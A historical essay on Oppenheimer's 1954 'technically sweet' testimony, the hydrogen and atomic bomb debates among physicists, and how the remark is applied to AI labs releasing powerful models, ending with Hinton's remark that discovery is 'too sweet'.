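# Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark and the early release of powerful AI

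## What did Oppenheimer say in 1954, and what did he mean?

J. Robert Oppenheimer, an American physicist, directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In April 1954, at a closed government hearing on whether he could keep his access to nuclear secrets, he testified that when you see something "technically sweet", you "go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after it works. AI researchers and their critics now apply the remark to companies that release powerful models before anyone has settled the rules for them. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies those models, used to paraphrase it when people asked about the risks of his research.

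Technical sweetness is the appeal of a problem or design that is elegant and looks as if it will work, regardless of whether anyone should build it. Oppenheimer didn't define the phrase himself. He used it at least twice during the hearing, on 13 and 16 April, both times to explain why his advice on the hydrogen bomb had changed. He was defending himself, and work on the hydrogen bomb had happened in nearly the opposite order to the one he described.

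### The hearing and the charge

The historian Polenberg (2002), in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, an abridged edition of the hearing transcript, starts with a letter that William Borden sent to the director of the FBI in November 1953. Borden, until recently the chief of staff of the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Within a month President Eisenhower had cut Oppenheimer off from secret information. On 21 December Lewis Strauss and Kenneth Nichols, the chairman and the general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons), handed him a draft of the charges. He had a day to decide whether to contest them or quietly give up his consultant's contract, and he chose to contest them. Polenberg thinks the administration feared Oppenheimer less than what Senator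 Joseph McCarthy would do if it left Oppenheimer alone.

Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's left-wing friends and causes in the 1930s and early 1940s, and a false story he told army security officers in 1943 about a Soviet espionage attempt. The rest concerned the hydrogen bomb, which fuses light atoms, unlike the atomic bomb, which splits heavy ones. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee, a panel of senior scientists and engineers that advised against a crash programme to build the new bomb. His accusers said he kept discouraging other physicists from working on it after the president had decided to proceed.

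A three-member board chaired by Gordon Gray heard more than thirty witnesses over four weeks. It voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, and on 29 June the commissioners agreed by four to one. The Government Printing Office had already published the transcript, with asterisks replacing the classified passages. The government released the missing words only much later, according to the Federation of American Scientists notice *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*.

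### The words and their setting

Oppenheimer made the remark on the second afternoon of the hearing, when his own lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked him to explain the committee's 1949 advice. In the declassified typescript, the Atomic Energy Commission's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954), he began by saying that the members had objected to the bomb because they "did not like the weapon", not because they thought it impossible to build. In saying so, he gave up an easy defence of their advice.

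Oppenheimer therefore had to explain why, if the committee had objected to the weapon itself, he as its chairman had backed the programme from 1951 on. He raised the problem himself, wondering aloud whether the committee would have taken the same view in 1949 with the technical knowledge that came later. He returned to the question a few minutes afterwards, though he said he did not find such speculation very meaningful. When people see something technically sweet, he said, they go ahead with it and argue about it only after the technical success. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb: "I do not think anybody opposed making it" (there were exceptions), and the debates about what to do with it came once it existed. He also could not well imagine that the committee's report would have had the same tone if the members had known in late 1949 what they knew by early 1951. He told the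 board to ask the others, because some of them would agree with him and some would not.

Later that afternoon he went further and said that, with the technical insight he now had, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of Soviet hands. It would have recommended going ahead "full steam" in 1949, he said, or even in 1945.

Three days later Gray pressed him on when his moral scruples had appeared. Oppenheimer said it was when he saw that "we would tend to use any weapon we had". Gray then suggested that his worry must have grown as the bomb became more practicable. Oppenheimer replied that, leaving use aside, his feeling about developing the bomb had gone the other way. He called the 1949 programme a "tortured thing" that made so little technical sense that one could also argue against wanting the bomb even if one could have it. The 1951 programme, he said,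 was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that", which left only the military, political and human problem of what to do with the bomb once the country had it.

The second version is more exact. On 13 April he had made it sound as if people who build things habitually pursue what is technically sweet. On 16 April he described how sweetness affects a debate. An elegant design stops people from asking whether anyone wants the result, a question that a clumsy design leaves open.

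### The argument came first

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb debate, dates the first discussions of the bomb to 1942. Los Alamos gave it a low priority in 1944, partly because the fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, would lose heat too fast to ignite. The remedy was to add tritium, a still heavier form that was very hard to produce. Oppenheimer supported the work during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, endorsed the commission's efforts from early 1947, and turned against the bomb again in the autumn of 1949. Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, changed his mind about as often. Galison and Bernstein complain that historians who rely too heavily on the 1954 transcript describe two fixed camps, for and against the bomb, that never existed. A theory of scientific behaviour based on one sentence of the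 transcript risks oversimplifying in the same way.

The question became urgent when the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller campaigned for an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb, then called the "super". On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote about it to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member of the advisory committee. He was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target except by ox cart. But he was worried about the danger of committing the country to it as the way to save the peace, not about the technical problem. He wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". So he already thought that somebody had to look into the bomb more than a year before the design he called sweet.

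The committee met on 29 and 30 October, with one of its members, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, away in Europe. In the first part of their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949), the members asked for studies of how to produce more bomb material and for atomic weapons that an army could use in the field. They thought only exploding a super would show whether its design worked, and that several tests might be necessary. Even so, they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. If it worked, its power would be limited only by the difficulty of delivering it, because one could keep adding cheap deuterium.

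None of the members would endorse the crash programme, but they disagreed about what to promise and explained their positions in two annexes. Six of them, including Conant and Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the bomb. They feared a "weapon of genocide". The six argued that if the Russians built one anyway, America's large stock of atomic bombs could already do comparable damage in reply, and that by holding back the country could set an example of limits on war. The other two, Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi, called the super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but made the commitment depend on how the Soviets responded to an offer of a joint pledge. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test, even without inspectors. Fermi told the 1954 board that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing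 before it was born".

In October 1949, before anyone knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, some of the best-placed weapons scientists in the world argued about whether to have one. Several had moral objections and put them in writing to the agency that would have to build it. This doesn't fit well with Oppenheimer's remark that people argue about what to do with something "technically sweet" only after they have made it work.

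They lost when Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that he had told the commission to keep working on every kind of atomic weapon, the hydrogen bomb among them, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control (Truman Library, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). His letter that day to David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, was more cautious. According to the archive's summary, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he told the commission to assess whether such a weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the effort to the commission and the Department of Defense. Although the letter could be read as ordering only an inquiry, Truman soon asked Congress for $260 million for plants to carry out the January directive, in a message of 7 July 1950 in the Truman Library (1950) collection.

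At that point there was no workable design. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told the board in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that when Truman made his decision "there was really no clear technical program that could be followed". The plan had seemed promising the previous autumn, but new calculations during 1950 made it look steadily worse. Bethe thought extra staff would not have helped, because nobody knew what work to give them. Gordon Dean, who succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, recalled that studies by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested the 1949 design was either impossible or would use up far too many atomic bombs.

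### What the sweet design changed

The solution came in early 1951. In outline, Teller and Ulam proposed using the energy of an atomic explosion to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel before igniting it. Bethe credited Teller and called the idea a stroke of genius of the kind nobody can plan. Oppenheimer also named Teller as the principal inventor. In the Atomic Energy Commission typescript, he then credited Ulam and others, but the censor replaced those words with asterisks in the 1954 version.

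Dean testified that in June 1951 he gathered everyone who might contribute for a two-day meeting at Princeton, with Oppenheimer presiding. Teller presented the new approach, and Bethe, Fermi and others worked through the calculations with him. By the end, Dean said, the bickering had stopped, everyone at the table was enthusiastic, and Oppenheimer was "almost thrilled". Within four days Dean had committed the commission to a new plant, although he had no money for it in the budget. This is a good illustration of technical sweetness, and it comes from a man who had disagreed with Oppenheimer in 1949, though he was now testifying on Oppenheimer's behalf.

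The design did not determine whether the United States would try to build the bomb, because Truman had decided that more than a year earlier. It did not drive the moral argument out of the committee either. The members already had a president's decision to obey, and Oppenheimer testified that in every later report on the subject they asked only how to get on with the work and never again raised the ethical and political issues of the annexes. Bethe remembered a directive from Truman that forbade the members to discuss the reasons for their advice, and said Oppenheimer followed it so strictly that he would no longer discuss policy with Bethe at all.

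Still, the decision alone would not have produced the bomb. Oppenheimer thought that without the ideas of 1951 the country would not have had it even in 1954. The decision probably helped bring those ideas about. When Gray asked whether the committee's attitude had caused delay, Bethe conceded that inspiration comes only on subjects people are working on, though he also knew of two important thermonuclear ideas from a period when Los Alamos was not actively working on the problem. On this account, politics led to work, the work led to a sweet idea, and the idea led to enthusiasm that made the work go very fast. Oppenheimer's remark describes the last part of that sequence well.

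Bethe's decisions are the best check on it. In October 1949 Teller tried to recruit him, and some of Teller's technical ideas impressed him. He refused after a long talk with a friend, the physicist Victor Weisskopf, persuaded him that even the victor in a war with hydrogen bombs would lose the things worth fighting for. He joined the work in the summer of 1950, after the Korean War broke out, while the design was still failing. He admitted that his main motive was the hope of proving the bomb impossible, since the United States would be safest if nobody could build one. The 1951 idea ended that hope, and Garrison's colleague Herbert Marks asked whether he would have felt differently in 1949 if the idea had existed then. Bethe thought he might have, and said that if such weapons were possible, "we should have that first and as soon as possible".

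One more attempt to stop and argue came in 1952. The State Department had a panel of outside advisers on disarmament that year, and its *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list both Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during the war, among those present on 6 May. The first full test was by then due in November, and Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone it. He thought it improper to set off the bomb just before the election and leave an incoming president to answer for it. He also thought the test would end any chance of the one agreement with the Soviet Union that he believed possible, a promise by both sides to make no more tests. Such a promise would have been self-policing, because each side would have known at once if the other broke it. In 1954 he still called going ahead a grave error.

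The test took place at Eniwetok, in the Marshall Islands, at the start of November 1952. Planners had expected a device weighing about 80 tons to explode with the force of about 5 million tons of TNT. America Comes Alive's *January 31, 1950, Truman announces support for hydrogen bomb* gives the actual yield as 10.4 million tons. Bush's proposal fits the pattern Oppenheimer described better than anything else in the story, because Bush asked what to do about the design after it had won over the scientists and the test had been scheduled.

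### Description, motive or excuse

People quote the remark to make at least three different points, and the evidence does not support them equally.

Taken as a description of behaviour, Oppenheimer's remark means that people build first and argue later. This was largely true of wartime Los Alamos. Bethe was "unhappy to admit" that he had paid little attention to the moral problem until the work was finished, and Galison and Bernstein found virtually no scientist who challenged the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat. It was clearly untrue in the autumn of 1949. The two cases differed in more than the quality of the physics. In 1943 the scientists believed they were racing Hitler, whereas by 1949 they had seen Hiroshima, they knew one another's views, and there was a committee whose job was to give advice.

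The remark is stronger and harder to test as a claim about motive, that people are moved by the elegance of a design. In 1949 the majority gave the bomb better than even odds, allowed that the Russians might get one, and still wanted an unconditional promise not to build it. Raising the odds to near certainty does not weaken that argument. The better design may have changed Oppenheimer's mind because he found it beautiful, or because it suggested to him that Soviet physicists would probably find the same trick, in which case an American promise would achieve very little. He gave both reasons on the same afternoon, the first in the "technically sweet" remark and the second in a summing-up that is rarely quoted. Bethe did not mention beauty in his answer. We could separate the two reasons if we knew how Oppenheimer responded to an ugly design that plainly worked, but nobody in the American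 programme had one in 1951.

My own word for the remaining reading would be too kind if it were anything but "excuse".

 

Oppenheimer had good reason to explain himself by appealing to technical sweetness. Gray was in effect asking where his scruples had been in 1942, if they were real, and where they had gone by 1951. The appeal answered both questions and made him look like any other physicist. His wording also helped, because saying that "you" go ahead avoids identifying anyone who made the choice. His memory of the period was also poor. On 16 April Roger Robb, the lawyer for the commission, read out two letters from Oppenheimer's own files, one from Seaborg and the one to Conant, and Oppenheimer had to take back what he had said about who had expressed a view before the October meeting.

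Oppenheimer's remark could be self-serving and still accurate, and Dean's story of the Princeton meeting supports it. Oppenheimer also stood by the conclusion as his own, telling Gray that once he saw how to build the bomb, it was clear to him that "one had to at least make the thing". But other people in his position didn't appeal to a general law. When asked what had become of his doubts, Bethe said that he still had them and that he had perhaps "done the wrong thing" in helping to make the bomb.

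### From building a bomb to releasing a model

Stripped of the hydrogen bomb, the argument that people now draw from the remark goes roughly like this:

1. A problem looks attractive and solvable to the people who are able to solve it.
2. They solve it before anyone has agreed on what the result is for.
3. Once the thing exists, the choices narrow. Rivals know that it can be done, people have spent money and reputation on it, and owners tend to use what they own.
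4. The public argument, when it comes, is therefore about how to live with the thing, and hardly at all about whether to have it.

The argument depends mostly on the narrowing of choices, which Oppenheimer's sentence of 13 April leaves out. If people could argue just as freely after the technical success as before it, the order would not matter much. Oppenheimer added this point only under Gray's questioning, when he conceded that in principle there was a sharp distinction between developing a weapon and committing oneself to use it, "but in fact we have not made it". Bethe had a similar thought but was more hopeful. In 1950 he had wanted one more try at an agreement with the Soviet Union, limited to perhaps six months or a year, because he expected countries to find it easier to renounce something that did not yet exist.

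Applying this to AI requires distinguishing between building a model, using it internally and releasing it. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It first builds a model, then moves to internal use, when its own staff and systems run the model before outsiders have access. Release, or deployment, means giving people outside the company access. It may start with limited access for a chosen few and move to general release, when anyone can use the model. A company can stop at any of these stages or stay at one for months.

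Oppenheimer was talking about building, while most of the complaints about AI companies are about release, so applying his remark to them takes a further argument. Several countries have built the hydrogen bomb and none has used it in war, so his fear that possession leads to use has not come true for the weapon he had in mind. Building and release are likely to be more closely linked for an AI company, which usually trains a model in order to sell access to it. But then the wish to sell, and not just technical sweetness, helps explain why the company goes ahead.

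"Premature" also needs care, because critics who call a release premature can mean that the product is not yet reliable, that nobody has adequately tested its dangers, or that there are no rules yet for its use. A release can be premature in one sense and not another, as when a company releases a reliable, well-tested model that no law covers. Bush's complaint in 1952 was of the third kind. He objected that the country had set off the device before trying for an agreement, and did not tell the board that the device was unsound or that its makers had skimped on their calculations.

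## Did nobody object to building the atomic bomb?

Oppenheimer's example of people building first and arguing later was the atomic bomb, which he thought nobody had opposed making. Most of the scientists who protested during the war wanted the bomb built but didn't want it used. Whether anyone objected to making it is therefore a separate question from whether anyone argued about its use before the first test explosion, on 16 July 1945.

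### Szilard tries to keep fission secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, was worrying about atomic bombs before anyone had split a uranium atom. In 1933 he thought of the chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases two more, which strike other nuclei. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how he patented the idea to get some control over it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late" to take any. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, as it was with the methods he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

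In January 1939, Szilard heard in New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many new neutrons each split released. Only two groups were doing experiments on this, one at Columbia University, around Fermi and Szilard, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Szilard wanted Fermi to keep the work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalled asking him why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi, who was in the room, replied that ten per cent wasn't remote if they might die of it.

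In March both groups found the neutrons. Fermi believed that scientists had a duty to publish, but Szilard and Teller outvoted him and he agreed to delay the Columbia papers. Then Joliot's group published. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons per fission, and he and his friends kept recruiting supporters. Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but editors would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had worked out much of the theory of the atom, also agreed, although he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep it secret.

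Joliot replied that he preferred to publish at once, for reasons that had little to do with technical sweetness. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all. Industrial nuclear power looked much closer, and they might have trouble raising money for it if others published first. They also couldn't believe that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees with loose ties to Columbia. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter without mentioning secrecy, and an American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already announced the French result.

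George Pegram, who had to decide for Columbia, then gave up on secrecy too. By Szilard's account, Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois already knew the Columbia results, and Pegram concluded that they were no longer secret. Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy. On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

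American physicists managed to censor themselves a year later, as German troops overran France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and within weeks his committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. Pegram had already asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and spent the war short of the rare alternative. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, more cautiously concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the Germans but may not have mattered much, because the German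 programme fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilard supported building the bomb. In the summer of 1939 he enlisted Albert Einstein to warn Roosevelt about it, and he spent much of the next year trying to get money for the work. He wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler. But he had begun arguing about the consequences seven years before anyone made a chain reaction work, whereas Oppenheimer's remark would lead one to expect the arguments to come only after the technical success.

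### Two people who would not make it

Lise Meitner had a better claim than most to a place on the project, since she and her nephew Otto Frisch had worked out what happens when uranium splits. When invited to join, she replied, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* dates this to 1943, while the National Park Service dates it to 1942. The later date fits better, because the invitation was to Los Alamos, which was only getting started in 1943. Her objection is the plainest from anyone involved in the discovery, but she was living in Sweden, outside the project, and nobody inside had to answer her.

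Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British to work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. In March 1944 he was at a dinner where General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat described his shock at hearing this while thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. When it became clear towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their own project, he asked to go home.

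Security officers responded with a dossier alleging that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that most of it was invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. In *The Atomic Bomb*, Nagamiya (2026) counts him as the only scientist who formally resigned at that point.

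Rotblat talked to some of the scientists who stayed, and long afterwards to others, about their reasons. The reason he heard most often was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. This is very nearly the attitude Oppenheimer described in his "technically sweet" remark. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to take up the question once there was peace. Some thought the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

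Rotblat's account is good evidence that technical sweetness motivated some of the scientists, but it has limits. He was writing four decades later, about people who had made the opposite choice to his own. He also said that the scientists who felt they needed a reason to continue were a minority, so curiosity was the most common reason only within that group. Most of the others, he thought, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, adds the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who admitted ruefully that in the race to finish he had forgotten to think about why he joined.

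### Bohr asks for talks with the Russians

Bohr, who sometimes talked to Rotblat at Los Alamos about the arms race he foresaw, took his worries to Roosevelt and Churchill. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, so that the three could start on international control before the bomb became a source of suspicion. He didn't ask anyone to stop work. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, he was sure that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood, and he thought effective control would require a very open world.

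Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944. The Substack writer johnw relates that Bohr waited five weeks for the meeting, got half the time he had been promised, and felt that Churchill had lectured him and his son "like schoolboys". Roosevelt gave Bohr an hour and a half on 26 August and seemed taken with his ideas. But when Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park the following month, they rejected his proposal outright. In their note, which Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they called for the utmost secrecy and for enquiries into Bohr's activities, and wrote that a bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese".

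Bohr had reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had no official reason to know about the bomb. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded Roosevelt's account of a visit from Frankfurter, in which the president had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Einstein suggested bypassing the politicians and informing leading scientists in the main countries directly. Bohr refused because he thought they should respect wartime security. The Hyde Park note was so secret that American officials could not find an authenticated copy after Roosevelt died. According to the U.S. State Department edition, Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

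### Chicago argues before the test

The largest wartime argument was at the Metallurgical Laboratory of the University of Chicago. By 1945 the scientists there had solved most of their main problems and had time to think about what came next. The army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but they held seminars anyway. Szilard tried to reach the president again, with a memorandum about the danger to American cities and a letter of introduction from Einstein. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard instead met James Byrnes, Truman's choice for secretary of state, who thought that having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable.

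Meanwhile Stimson had set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, served as its scientific panel. On 1 June the committee agreed that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Compton briefed his staff the next day, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the briefing set off a flurry of activity at Chicago. Byers thinks that Compton left out the advice to use the bomb at once. If so, the scientists who then argued against a surprise attack didn't know that the committee had already recommended one.

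A committee of seven scientists, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished its report on 11 June 1945. Its members included Szilard and Seaborg, who later served on Oppenheimer's advisory committee. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) reasoned that secrecy could not protect the United States for long, because scientists abroad already knew the basic physics. They guessed that other countries would catch up in three or four years (the Soviet Union took four). They believed that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. They recommended first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

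In the best-known wartime protest against the bomb, Franck's group also argued that if control looked hopeless, the government should put off even a demonstration, so that other countries would start late, and use the time to make more bombs and develop them further. To explain why scientists who had started the project should now hesitate, they wrote that they had started it out of fear of Germany. A censor later blotted out the next sentence. Wellerstein (2012) deciphered most of it in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. In it, the group feared that other nations would come to see America as "a nascent Germany", though he isn't certain of the word "nascent".

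Oppenheimer's panel replied five days later. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, reported that their scientific colleagues disagreed, with proposals ranging from a purely technical demonstration to the military use most likely to make Japan surrender. The panel couldn't think of a demonstration likely to end the war, and concluded that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They recommended that, before using the bomb, the government tell Russia, France and China about it, as well as Britain, and ask for suggestions about cooperation. They also said they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power had raised. Oppenheimer signed for all four members a month before the first test, although in 1954 he remembered the debate they had summarized as coming afterwards.

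In July Compton had the Chicago staff polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions he polled. He dated the ballot to Thursday 18 July, but it took place on Thursday 12 July, the date Nagamiya gives.

| What to do with the bomb | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it in the way most effective for a quick surrender at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
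| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate it publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option is also the vaguest, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean anything from a blast over open water to the bombing of a small city. Depending on the reading, either 85 per cent or about 40 per cent of the voters wanted something gentler than the bombing of Hiroshima. Only 19 of the 150 voters wanted to rule out military use in that war, and the ballot had no question about whether to go on making bombs.

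Szilard was also collecting signatures. The early version of his petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using the bomb in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at Chicago signed it. Szilard sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos on 4 July. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he reminded his colleagues that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and said that scientists who kept quiet would have less excuse than those Germans. He then softened the text to win more support. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Seventy people, including Szilard, signed this version.

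According to Nagamiya, Groves blocked the petition and it never reached Truman. Groves had been looking for evidence against Szilard since at least 4 July, when he wrote to Churchill's science adviser about him. Gene Dannen, who maintains an archive of Szilard's papers, has published the letter as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (1945). Dannen found lists in the same government file as the petition that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", often with the dates they had left the project. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation.

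### Why the argument stayed small, and why it grew

Fear of Germany did most to keep the scientists quiet in the early years. Those who believed that Hitler might get the bomb first had a reason to work on it even if they didn't find the physics beautiful. But that fear can't explain what happened after 1944. On 27 March 1945 Groves and the under secretary of war, who had the power to decide, discussed whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. According to Groves's record, quoted by Byers, they agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". Groves added that backing out would ruin the "reputations of everyone who had authorized or urged or even permitted the work", which is a much less flattering motive than curiosity.

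Because of secrecy, few people could take part in the debate. Congress didn't know about the Interim Committee, and the public didn't know there was anything to debate. Even at Chicago, John Simpson, one of the younger physicists, had no idea that Franck and Szilard were discussing the same questions as he was. The Nuclear Museum is unsure whether Stimson ever saw the Franck Report, and quotes Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted it, remembering a "soundproof wall" between the scientists and Washington. Scientists couldn't compare notes about physics or politics because the work was divided into sealed compartments. Szilard told senators that this division had delayed the project by eighteen months, according to the newspaper report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*.

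The argument over the bomb grew in 1945 partly because Germany was beaten and partly because the bomb now seemed likely to work. In 1939 Fermi could dismiss Szilard's concerns as improbable, but by 1945 physicists had little doubt that the bomb would explode, and officials were about to choose a target. Scientists at Chicago and Los Alamos both knew the physics and knew that Germany was finished. Those at Chicago, who had largely solved their problem, argued about the bomb, while those at Los Alamos, who were still struggling with theirs, mostly didn't. The difference could reflect the pull of a "technically sweet" problem, but exhaustion and a deadline would explain it equally well.

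### The Baruch Plan

Politicians took up international control in earnest only after Hiroshima. In early 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer and Lilienthal proposed an international authority to own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. Any national plant of this kind would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge what a country intended. In June Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations. He added penalties that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the system was working.

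Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposal that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, then settle the controls, with the veto intact. Each side was asking the other to go first, since the American plan would have let the United States keep its monopoly while inspectors examined the Soviet Union, and the Soviet plan would have had the United States disarm in return for a promise. In July the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not come into force without Soviet consent.

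The best reason to think talks in 1944 would have gone better is that nobody had a bomb yet, so nobody would have had to give one up first. An offer from an ally during the war might also have looked more sincere than one from a rival that had just destroyed two cities, as Franck's group warned. The panel advised telling Russia beforehand, but at Potsdam Truman told Stalin only that America had a powerful new weapon.

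But the disagreement over inspection would have existed in 1944 too. Bohr thought control required openness, the thing Stalin's government was least able to offer. At Potsdam Stimson, who had favoured control, began to have doubts. In a memorandum to Truman cited by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he argued that no control body could work effectively if it had to rely on an autocratic nation. The news would not have surprised Stalin either, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing him secrets since about 1943. Early talks would therefore probably have failed too. But they would have risked very little, since Churchill and Roosevelt were protecting a secret that Stalin already had. Not trying looks like a mistake even if the chance of success was small.

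### How far the claim holds for the wartime bomb

Oppenheimer was nearly right that nobody opposed making the bomb. Meitner refused to work on it and Rotblat left the project, but it's hard to name a third scientist who objected. Even Szilard and Franck defended the decision to build it.

Oppenheimer was wrong that the debate about what to do with the bomb came only after it was built. Bohr had raised the question with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, and Oppenheimer had helped to answer it in June 1945. He could fairly have said that the debate came too late to matter and that the people having it could not reach the people deciding. Curiosity kept some of the scientists working after their original reason had gone. But Groves would have gone ahead whether or not they found the problem technically sweet, and he stopped the petition.

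## Does the remark describe the people who build AI?

AI researchers have more say over their work than the physicists under Groves had, because some of them founded and still run AI companies. Their motives therefore matter more. Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known account of his own motives in 2015, at a Royal Society conference in London.

### From Oppenheimer to Hinton

Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation between Bostrom and Geoffrey Hinton at the end of a conference. Bostrom had recently published a book arguing that machines more intelligent than people might wipe humanity out. Hinton, who was then at Google, told him that he didn't expect true AI before 2070 and that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". Bostrom asked if he meant that AI would not be a cause for good. Hinton said he thought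 political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, then. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Hinton's word "sweet" reminded Khatchadourian of Oppenheimer, but Hinton was making a different claim. Oppenheimer gave in to the hydrogen bomb once he could see how to build it, whereas Hinton wanted to find out something he didn't yet know. His motive was closer to the plain scientific curiosity that Rotblat met at Los Alamos. His admission is also more damaging, because he had already asked what people would do with the invention, had come to a gloomy answer, and was carrying on.

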